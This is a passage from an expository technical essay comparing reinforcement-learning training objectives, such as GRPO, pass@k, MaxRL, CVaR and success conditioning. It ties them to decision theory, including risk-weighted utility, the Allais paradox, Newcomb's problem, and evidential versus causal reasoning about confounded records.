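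2p(1 − p) × 1 + p² × 1.5 = 2p − p²/2.

The slope is 2 − p, so an improvement on a prompt the model almost always fails counts about twice as much as the same improvement on one it almost always solves. This difference increases with group size.

For GRPO with groups of eight, the first and eighth correct answers each add about 0.33 to the score, while the fourth and fifth each add about 0.22. These figures leave out the small constant added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. So GRPO still maximises the expected value of a score, but the score is for a whole group of attempts, and how much one success adds to it depends on how many others there are.

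### How GRPO amplifies success

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates the weight GRPO gives each success and failure. If p is the probability of success, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the weights from 1 − p and −p to √((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer result still has the larger weight in absolute value. The weights are 3 and −1/3 when p is 0.1, and 1/3 and −3 when p is 0.9.

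GRPO usually includes a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the reference model that training started with. Mroueh studies an idealised version that finds the best policy exactly in each round and leaves out clipping, a limit on how much the update rewards changing an answer's probability. In this version, the odds of success after each round are

p_new/(1 − p_new) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) × exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))),

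where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and p is the rate in the previous round. (The formula again ignores the small constant.) The exponential is always above 1, so the new success rate is always higher than the reference model's. It need not rise in every round, though. If β is 1 and the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the rate jumps to about 76%, drops to 53% and eventually settles near 45%.

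A model that never succeeds on a prompt does not improve on it, because training multiplies the odds of success and those odds are zero. In Mroueh's experiment, GRPO raised a small language model's success rate on grade-school mathematics questions from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely changed the rate on questions that the model had never answered correctly.

In each round, Mroueh's solution multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. Training therefore changes how often the model succeeds without changing the relative frequency of the means it uses when it does. If the reference model reaches the right answer by algebra twice as often as by trial and error, the trained model does too. Real training works with samples and approximate updates, so it can drift towards one method by chance.

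### Succeeding at least once

Programmers sometimes need only one good answer, for instance when they can test several candidate programs automatically. They then care about pass@k, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) defines as the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* trains for pass@k directly by transforming the rewards of a group of samples before an ordinary policy-gradient update. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), such training is also meant to keep the model's answers diverse so that it continues to explore.

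*RSPO* (2025) uses the slope of pass@k, k(1 − p)^(k−1), to show when this objective strengthens an update. For k = 8, the objective gives improvements more weight than average reward does if p is below about 0.26, and less if p is higher. At p = 0.9 the slope is less than a millionth, so training does almost nothing to preserve performance on a prompt the model already answers well. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how this can lower pass@1, the ordinary success rate, if changes that help with hard prompts hurt with easy ones. The update in the table lowers pass@1 in this way.

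For graded rewards, the counterpart is max@k, the expected value of the best result in k attempts. Training for max@k can favour gambles with a lower average reward. In Annie's first chocolate trade, keeping her 49 bars scores 0.49 however many attempts we allow. The ticket, a 1% chance of 100 bars, scores 0.01 on average, but the best of 70 independent tickets has an expected score of 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.505. A program trained for max@70 should therefore take the ticket, even though it has a 99% chance of ending up with nothing if it then gets only one attempt.

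### Maximum likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects pass@k with the logarithm. The logarithm has the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore means raising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary training on average reward keeps only the first term.

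The method, MaxRL, samples N answers and adds up the gradients of log π for the correct ones, as REINFORCE does, but divides the sum by the number of correct answers instead of by N. *RL2ML* (2026) also explains that this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first N terms in the expansion of log p. Extra samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas with REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

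*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large gains from this change. In a maze task, MaxRL with four attempts per maze did better than REINFORCE with a baseline and 128 attempts per maze. In a larger test, language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's first-try success was similar to or higher than GRPO's. MaxRL was also 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO at repeated sampling with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers.

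Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. They argue that a flexible enough model would reach p = 1 on every prompt, which maximises all the objectives at once. They also point out that the usual statistical justification for log p, maximum likelihood, does not carry over naturally when a prompt has several correct answers.

The MaxRL results are compatible with this, since Davis and Recht allow that h may affect how training proceeds. But the results suggest that the effect is large for models still far from perfect. On an image-classification task where success was rare at first, REINFORCE made no real progress, even though its objective was average reward. MaxRL learned the task from the same kind of reward. A designer who wants a high average reward may therefore do better by training on a different objective.

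### Succeeding sooner

Discounting can separate expected return from the probability of success even when there is only one task. Suppose a program can take a slow route, which succeeds at step 50 with probability 0.9, or a quick one, which succeeds at step 5 with probability 0.8. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 0.98 per step, the expected returns are

- slow route: 0.9 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33
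- quick route: 0.8 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.72.

The program should take the quick route, even though this lowers its chance of ever succeeding. The slow route is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.997.

On Murphy's interpretation of discounting, 0.33 and 0.72 are the chances of success if the interaction has a 2% chance of ending at each step. This justifies the discount if something really might interrupt the program. Otherwise, the program is maximising the probability of success in an imaginary environment that is more dangerous than the real one.

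Discounting also affects choices between actions that are all certain to succeed. Suppose one action succeeds at step 50, and another succeeds at step 1 or step 99 with equal probability. The average wait is the same, but the first action has an expected return of 0.36 and the second 0.56. Succeeding early raises the return by more than succeeding late lowers it, because each further step of delay reduces the return by less than the one before. A discounted objective therefore favors uncertain timing over fixed timing when the average wait is the same, even if the designer only meant to encourage speed.

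### Thresholds and bad outcomes

The objectives so far all average a score over attempts or groups of attempts. Others depend on how the returns are spread out. A threshold objective is the probability that the return reaches some level. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst returns, such as the worst 10%.

Suppose Rhys the dealer can have eight bicycles for certain, or flip a coin for twenty bicycles or none. The coin flip has the higher mean, 10 against 8. But if he needs at least five bicycles to open his shop, his probability of opening it is 1 with the certain eight and only 0.5 with the coin flip. CVaR at 10%, the mean of the worst 10% of outcomes, is also higher for the certain eight, because the worst 10% of coin flips all yield nothing. At 60%, the coin flip's CVaR is still only 3.3 bicycles, because the worst 60% of outcomes include all the losing flips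 and a fifth of the winning ones. The coin flip has the higher CVaR only when the fraction is above 5/6.

A threshold objective does not always encourage caution. If Rhys needed fifteen bicycles, the coin flip would be his only chance.

These objectives may require a program to keep track of the reward it has already collected. Imagine that a program buys bicycles in two rounds. In the second round it can take four for certain or accept a 60% chance of ten, with nothing otherwise. If its return is the number of bicycles, it should always gamble, because the gamble adds six on average, whatever happened in the first round. But suppose the goal is to finish with at least ten:

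- With six bicycles from the first round, taking four more guarantees success, while gambling succeeds 60% of the time.
- With two bicycles from the first round, taking four more guarantees failure, while gambling still succeeds 60% of the time.

If the program's state includes only the options in the second round, the program cannot tell these situations apart. Designers can fix this by adding the running total to the state. They can then train for the threshold with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward at the end, which makes the threshold objective an expected return.

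Maximising CVaR is equivalent to choosing some level c and then maximising c minus the average shortfall below c, divided by the chosen fraction. If c is ten, the program with six bicycles should take the certain four, because that leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 1.6. With two bicycles it should gamble, because the average shortfall is then 3.2, compared with 4 if it takes the certain four. The running total therefore matters here too, but the right c depends on the whole policy, so the designer does not know in advance which reward to use.

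### Risk as a third ingredient

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that rational people need not maximise expected utility. Expected utility theory represents how much an agent values each end and how likely each action is to bring it about. Buchak argues that when one action guarantees something fairly good and another offers a chance of something much better, the agent must also decide how much risk of a worse result to accept for that chance.

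Buchak illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only if the second $50 is worth less to each of them than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

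To represent Bob, Buchak adds a risk function r. If a gamble gives outcome x₂ with probability p and a worse outcome x₁ otherwise, its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

With more than two outcomes, the formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as that better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility is proportional to money, the coin flip is worth $25, because the chance of gaining $100 has weight 0.25 instead of 0.5. The worse of two independent coin flips also averages $25, since it pays $100 only if both flips win.

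If the goal is all-or-nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0, the formula reduces to r(p). If r always increases, Bob would then choose whatever made success most likely, just as an expected-utility maximiser would. Buchak therefore disagrees with the standard theory only about choices with at least three possible outcomes.

A risk function does not explain why the update in the table raises GRPO's objective, either. The update lowers the probability of answering a random prompt correctly, so it lowers the expected value of every increasing r. It raises GRPO's objective because GRPO applies its function to each prompt separately before averaging.

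Buchak's theory still restricts what counts as taking means to ends. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, under the theory, improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, though not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. CVaR breaks this rule. If Rhys gets a free raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning a bicycle, the average of his worst 10% of outcomes stays at zero. A program that maximised this average would have no reason to take the ticket, even though taking it is a means to getting a bicycle.

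### The reply from expected utility

The best-known case for a theory like Buchak's is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Buchak describes someone who prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people share these preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

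0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m),

and the second requires the reverse. No utilities satisfy both. But with r(p) = p² and utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the first pair scores 0.02 against 0.0121, and the second pair scores 1 against 0.9901, so Buchak's formula allows both preferences.

Defenders of expected utility reply that these preferences are inconsistent because they violate the Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two options give the same result when some event happens, an agent's preference between them should match their preference assuming the event does not happen. The second pair is equivalent to a draw from 100 tickets. On 89 of them, both options pay $1 million. On the other eleven, the safe option pays $1 million, while the gamble pays $5 million on ten and nothing on one. Before the draw, the agent prefers the safe option. But if they learn that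 their ticket is one of the eleven, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the safe option, so they now prefer the gamble.

A bookmaker could exploit this by charging the agent a fee to switch. The agent would then get the gamble's results minus the fee, so it would have done better to choose the gamble at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories that reject the Sure-Thing Principle.

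Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, sets out Buchak's answer. The bookmaker succeeds only against someone who follows their current preference at each step without planning ahead. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the beginning and keeps to it, so the bookmaker gets nothing. A sophisticated agent predicts their own later choices and might pay not to learn about the ticket too early. Buchak denies that this payment is irrational, because someone who knows they would switch cannot really choose the better sequence, which is to learn about the ticket and still keep the safe option.

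The resolute answer suits training objectives quite well. An objective such as CVaR scores a whole policy from the start of an episode, so the best policy is already a plan. The problem returns if the trained program recalculates the best way to continue halfway through, since it may then abandon the plan that scored best.

Another reply is to keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million might be worse than just winning nothing, and if the two have separate utilities, the Allais preferences become consistent with expected utility theory. Pettigrew (2015) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if we may always redescribe outcomes, the theory's constraints could become trivial. Scoring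 groups of attempts has a similar drawback, because we can describe GRPO as maximising an expected value only by scoring something other than the single answer a user will receive.

In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that the two theories seldom differ much in practice if agents evaluate long courses of action instead of single choices. For example, with r(p) = p², Bob values one coin flip at $25. If he applies the same function to his total winnings from 100 flips, he values the series at about $4,700, or $47 a flip, because the total is unlikely to be far from $5,000. Thoma adds that if Bob judges each flip separately, it is harder to claim that r captures a steady attitude to risk. The same reasoning applies to a program trained on a risk-sensitive function of its total return. If an episode contains many small, independent gambles, the program should treat each one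 almost as if it were maximising the mean, and caution will matter mainly for the few gambles large enough to change the total.

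## Choosing actions by assuming success

Reward training usually estimates how good an action was and then makes good actions more likely. In another family of methods, a program learns from its records which actions tended to precede good results, without making this estimate, and then acts as if a good result were certain.

### Rewards as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced upside-down reinforcement learning, in which reward is an input to the program, given in commands such as "get this much reward within this much time". To train the program, the designer picks two moments in its past, pretends that the reward it collected between them was the command, and treats the actions it took as the correct response. Any two moments give an example, so a run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million examples.

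*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The program learns from a fixed record of states, actions and returns, where the return is the reward still to come at each step. The user then prompts it with a high return, and it produces actions that went with such returns in the record. On three of four Atari games, it did about as well as conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong value-based method.

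Chen and colleagues wrote that their program, Decision Transformer, "simply outputs the optimal actions". Later work qualifies this claim. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as closer to imitation, with the desired return as an extra input, and warns that the program is limited by its data. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues treat Decision Transformer as essentially one round of upside-down reinforcement learning. They prove that repeated rounds lead to the best policy in a deterministic environment and, under some further conditions, to a nearly best one in a slightly random environment. In more random ones, a tiny change in the probabilities of events can abruptly change how often the program reaches its goals.

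### Habit multiplied by influence

For a pass-or-fail task, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action given success:

P(a | success) = π(a) × P(success | a) / P(success),

where π is the policy that produced the records. The fraction P(success | a)/P(success) is the ratio that hindsight methods use to assign credit, so the new policy is the old habit multiplied by a measure of how much the action raises the probability of success.

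Suppose the old policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8. Then

P(A | success) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.45/0.53 ≈ 0.85.

The program still takes the worse action 85% of the time, and its success rate rises only from 53% to 54.5%. If it collects new records and repeats the process, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The odds start at 9 to 1, fall to about 1.37 to 1 after four rounds, and reach 0.86 to 1 after five, when B becomes the more likely action. Always taking the most probable action would not speed this up, because the program would take A every time and its new records would contain no examples of B.

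*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that an exact round of this process never lowers the probability of success. To a first approximation, the round also gives the largest improvement possible within a certain distance of the old policy. For a single choice, the relative improvement is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, all squared. In the example this is (0.09/0.53)², or about 2.9%, which raises the probability of success from 53% to 54.5%.

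The improvement can be tiny even when the better action is easy to identify. In Russo's example, a program picks each of two actions half the time, and the actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of picking them to 0.495 and 0.505 respectively, which closes only 1% of the gap between the program's success rate and the best possible one.

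Russo left open what happens after many rounds. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly general conditions the program approaches the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, however good it is. Their guarantees on how fast this happens are much weaker than those for standard methods that compute values, but they see some benefit in slow changes because these keep learning stable.

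### Counting on luck

Graded returns cause a more serious problem, because somebody has to decide which return to assume. Suppose a safe action always returns 6, and a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In a record containing both, every return of 10 follows the gamble. A program that assumes a return of 10 will therefore always gamble and get 1 on average instead of 6.

The gamble is the only means to getting 10, but it is a poor means to a high expected return. The program treats a lucky outcome as if its action had controlled it, because it learns what to do only from the gambles that yielded 10 and ignores the 90% that yielded nothing.

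Assuming a return of 6 would fix this example, but a realistic target is not always enough. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a task with three actions, which the records contain in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5, and the third is also a losing gamble. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third the gamble. A program that assumes a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages

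2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would not help, because these are the correct proportions.

Paster and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on this gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the records came from a policy that always played there and could win if the opponent did not block it. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the program got a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The records had 100,000 steps for the gambling task, a million for Connect Four and five million for 2048. The table gives the best average return each method reached, where 1 is the maximum. ESPER is the fix that Paster and colleagues propose.

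| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (0.2 in the paper's text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The two figures for Connect Four conflict, so it is unclear whether Decision Transformer beat CQL. It did worse than ESPER by either figure. On 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with all of the records than with 5% of them.

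### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove that a program trained in this way can reliably achieve a target if and only if the target carries no information about the environment's luck. That is, learning that an episode hit the target must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the actions taken. A return of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

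ESPER therefore labels each episode with the average return of a group of episodes, instead of the episode's own return. A neural network sorts the episodes into groups, and training penalises it if knowing the group helps to predict the environment's next state. ESPER then trains a policy to act on the labels. With the safe action and the gamble, the natural groups are the episodes that used each action, with labels of 6 and 1. No episode is labelled 10 any more, and a policy given the command 6 chooses the safe action. The method depends on a good predictor of the environment, and its results can vary with how the network groups the episodes.

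In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that two different ways of behaving can have the same average return, so a policy conditioned only on the average may blend them. Their program instead conditions on a learned code for each way of behaving. Training removes information about chance events from these codes. To choose an action, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return of each, and acts on the best.

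Both fixes reintroduce the expected returns that Decision Transformer was designed to do without. Schmidhuber had already proposed in 2019 that commands in random environments should specify expected rewards.

Russo describes a way to keep conditioning on success without estimating averages. If returns lie between 0 and 10, we can label each episode a success with probability equal to its return divided by 10. The safe action then succeeds 60% of the time and the gamble 10%, so a program that used both equally often will now choose the safe action with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. This works because each action's probability of success is proportional to its expected return.

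Designers often use a threshold instead, and count every return above it as a success. Russo shows this can help or hurt. In one example, 99 options have an average reward of 0.5 but usually give close to 0 or 1, while another option reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold identifies the reliable option better than random labels do, but a very high one favours the volatile options, because only they often give almost exactly 1.

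In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) conditioned a robot's policy on advantages, training it to follow instructions using camera images. A separate network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and the method uses changes in this prediction to estimate each action's advantage. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled by whether its advantage was high, and the robot then acts as if the label were "high". An advantage estimated from a single attempt can still reflect some luck, but the prediction averages over possible later outcomes.

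The full method more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. Human corrections during training contributed to these gains, but the conditioning also did much better than a policy-gradient method in a direct comparison. Amin and colleagues give a more general formula that can reduce the influence of habit by raising the ratio of new to old probabilities to a power β. In the example with A and B, one round with β = 5 would have the same effect as five ordinary rounds.

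### Control as inference

The same optimism can arise in planning, even if the agent knows all the odds. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a framework that adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step for whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the reward. (This is a valid probability only if rewards are zero or negative, but we can subtract a constant from all of them to ensure that.) The agent assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it probably took.

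In a deterministic environment, this favours the actions with the highest total reward. In a random one, assuming success also changes the agent's beliefs about chance events. Take the safe action and the gamble again, and subtract 10 from each reward. The probabilities of optimality are

- safe action: e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018
- gamble: 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.100.

An agent with no prior preference between gambling and the alternative will gamble about 85% of the time. The gamble has a 10% chance of winning, but given that the agent gambled and the result was optimal, the probability that it won is 0.1/0.10004, or about 99.96%.

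Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it has some control over the environment as well as its own actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) identifies the same problem in planning methods that condition on reaching a goal. These methods favour sequences in which chance events go the agent's way.

Levine's remedy fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values, so the inference can change only the policy. The gamble's value is then its ordinary average, 1, and the safe action's value is 6. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value, so it chooses the safe action about 99.3% of the time. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) includes this restriction in its description of control as inference, and notes that without it the assumed environment would make high-value states more likely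 than they really are.

The uncorrected inference also uses expected value, but on an exponential scale. An action's probability of optimality is the expected value of e raised to its total reward, which gives very high returns enormous weight. Dividing all the rewards by 10 first makes the scale much less steep. The probabilities of optimality are then about 0.67 for the safe action and 0.43 for the gamble, so the agent prefers the safe action.

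### Whether this is a third account of means

P(a | success), the probability that an agent who achieved a goal took action a, does not measure how much a is a means to that goal. If it did, every fixed habit would be a means to every goal. Suppose a program always presses an unconnected button before starting a task. It will have pressed the button before every success, so the probability of pressing it given success is 1, even though the button does nothing.

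Dividing by the old policy's probability removes this problem, leaving P(success | a)/P(success). This ratio compares the chance of success after the action with the chance beforehand, as Lin's version of probabilism does (leaving aside whether the records show what the action causes). If the labels make success proportional to the return, the same ratio compares expected values. So conditioning on success follows one of the two familiar accounts, depending on what counts as success, but adds a bias towards actions the old policy already made likely. A program that assumes a return of 10 is still raising the probability of a goal, though not one its designer really had.

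Caution about rarely tried actions does not justify the bias, because the bias remains when the program has ample evidence about both actions. If B has succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and A in 45 of 90, the program has less evidence about B and should perhaps not switch to it at once. If B has succeeded in 80,000 of 100,000 attempts and A in 450,000 of 900,000, there is almost no doubt that B is better. The formula gives the same result in both cases, and the program chooses A 85% of the time.

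## Evidence for success versus causing success

Rain is more common on days when people carry umbrellas, but leaving your umbrella at home is not a means to a dry day. In the same way, a program's records may show that success was more common after one action than after another, even if the choice of action had no effect on it.

The accounts of promotion all rank actions by a probability given the action, either P(G | A) for an all-or-nothing goal or P(o | A) for an outcome that fits the goal to some degree. Read literally, these are conditional probabilities, which measure how likely the goal is on the evidence that the action takes place. Leaving the umbrella at home then seems to promote a dry day. Lin avoids this result by requiring the action to causally make the goal more likely. Sharadin and Dellsén define expected fit with conditional probabilities, but point out that we could instead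 use the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent acted. They take no official stand on which is better.

The choice between conditional and causal probabilities is separate from the choice between objective chances and degrees of belief, since both chances and degrees of belief can be conditional or causal. Sharadin and Dellsén accept both chances and degrees of belief. Chances determine what an action in fact promotes, and someone's degrees of belief determine what it promotes according to that person.

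Decision theorists draw the same line between two theories of rational choice. If U(o) is the utility of outcome o, then

- evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest Σ P(o | a) × U(o), and
- causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the highest Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The notation do(a), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the situation sets the action to a without changing anything that normally influences the action. Making everyone leave their umbrellas at home would not change the weather, so P(dry | do(no umbrella)) is the ordinary chance of a dry day. If we replace U with fit, the two formulas become the evidential and causal versions of expected fit. For an all-or-nothing goal, they reduce to P(G | a) and P(G | do(a)).

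*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, explains the difference with a decision table, which lists the possible states of the world and the outcome of each action in each state. EDT requires states whose probabilities do not depend on the action, while CDT requires only that the action does not causally influence the states.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor examined you and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

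The conditional expectations strongly favour taking one box:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

But your choice cannot change what the predictor has already done. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, the causal expectations are q × $1,000,000 for one box and q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for both. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so CDT recommends both, while EDT recommends one. They disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip, since the conditional expectation is higher for one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

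The two readings can also differ on whether an action is a means to a goal at all. Suppose your goal is to leave with at least a million dollars. On the evidential reading, taking one box rather than both promotes this goal, because the probability of success is 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. On the causal reading, the probability is q either way, so neither choice promotes it.

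### Arguments for one box and for two

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so get rich. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Agents who follow EDT almost always leave as millionaires, and agents who follow CDT almost never do.

Defenders of CDT reply that the two groups had different opportunities. Most one-boxers faced a full box, and most two-boxers faced an empty one. Among people who faced a full box, two-boxers left with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. Among people who faced an empty box, two-boxers left with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. The predictor rewards people for being the sort who take one box, but it does so before anybody chooses.

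People who give this reply concede that being that sort of person is an advantage. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that you should commit to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. But a binding commitment made then influences the predictor, unlike a choice made after the prediction.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the comparison of wealth more precise by asking which theory a policy-maker should promote in a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which promoting CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Promoting CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it is the better policy only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor that used only age, sex and education might still be fairly accurate, but teaching people a decision theory would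 not affect its predictions. Δ would then be 0, and promoting EDT would cost each person $1,000. If the predictor also detected signs of this teaching in people's eye movements, and Δ was 0.01, promoting EDT would gain each person $9,000 on average. Which theory is better to have therefore depends on why the predictions are accurate, and the wealth of existing one-boxers does not settle it.

Causalists argue for taking both boxes because you get $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Evidentialists reply that you would be ignoring good evidence, because someone about to take both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty. Causalists accept this forecast but deny that it is a reason to choose differently.

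EDT gives a strange result if you can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once you know what it contains, your choice provides no further evidence about it, so EDT recommends taking both boxes whether you see a million dollars or nothing. Someone who follows EDT can work this out in advance, yet EDT still recommends taking only the opaque box if she doesn't look. If the predictor is just as good at predicting people who look, EDT even recommends paying to avoid looking, because she can expect $101,000 if she looks and takes both boxes, but $900,000 if she doesn't look and takes one. An evidentialist can answer that people who refuse to look do end up richer, but this repeats the original argument from wealth.

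MacDermott and colleagues also describe functional decision theory, which evaluates a whole policy by what would follow if every copy or prediction of the agent reflected it. Under this theory, an agent should take one box even when it can see the million, because a predictor who expected it to take both would not have put the million there.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. If it only exploits statistical patterns, which could make it moderately accurate, you should take both boxes. But near-perfect accuracy would require simulating your thoughts, and if a simulated person would be conscious, you could not tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulation. Suppose you think each is equally likely and care only about the real person's winnings. Taking one box then has a 0.5 chance of causing the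 predictor to put $1,000,000 in it, an expected gain of $500,000, while taking both has a 0.5 chance of adding $1,000, an expected gain of $500. In this case, CDT also recommends taking one box.

Neal's argument lets a causalist share the intuition that taking both boxes from a nearly perfect predictor would be foolish, but it does not help an evidentialist when the predictor uses statistical patterns. In that version, there is little reason to take one box except that people who do so tend to end up rich, and those people were already likely to get the million.

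### Records with a hidden cause

Evidence for success can also differ from causal influence on success in ordinary data. Suppose Rhys, the bicycle dealer, has a workshop where a mechanic repairs bicycles by method X or method Y. Half the bicycles are easy to repair and half are hard. The mechanic can tell which are easy and prefers X for those.

| Bicycle | How often the mechanic uses X | Success rate of X | Success rate of Y |
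|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Y works better on both kinds of bicycle. But the workshop's records list only the method and the result, and Rhys trains a program on them. Among the repairs that used X, 90% were on easy bicycles, and among those that used Y, only 10% were. The conditional probabilities of success are therefore

- P(success | X) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
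- P(success | Y) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

If the program used one method on every bicycle, half of them would be easy whichever method it used:

- P(success | do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5
- P(success | do(Y)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Statisticians call the difficulty of the repair a confounder, because it influences both the choice of method and the result. In general, if θ is the hidden factor, the conditional probability weights the success rates by P(θ | a), and the causal probability weights them by P(θ).

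A program that acts by assuming success would choose X with probability 0.74/(0.74 + 0.36), or about 67%, because the mechanic uses each method on half the bicycles. The success rate would then fall from 55% to about 53%, rather than rise to about 62% as one would predict from the records, because the program has no information about which bicycles are easy. Russo's guarantee that such a step never lowers the success rate does not apply here, since the mechanic chose with information that the program lacks.

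This case is not an objection to EDT, because a careful evidentialist would not choose X. The mechanic's use of X is a sign that a bicycle is easy to repair, but the program's use of X is not, because the program knows nothing about the bicycle. If we use the right probabilities, conditioning on the program's own choices gives 0.5 and 0.6, just as intervening does.

Sjölander discusses a similar case, the smoking lesion, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If everyone followed EDT or CDT, and the lesion did not affect their theories or beliefs, it would not influence who smoked, and the correlation that was supposed to mislead evidentialists would disappear. Newcomb's problem is harder to dismiss, because the predictor may remain accurate about people who have thought carefully about what to do.

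### Why exploration helps

A program that learns from its own random choices usually avoids the workshop's problem. Suppose it observes s and uses a fresh random number to choose an action with probability π(a | s). The action then provides no information about the hidden factor θ beyond what s provides, so P(θ | a, s) = P(θ | s). The conditional and causal probabilities of success therefore use the same weights and are equal. If the program in the workshop tried each method at random, it would record success rates of about 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y.

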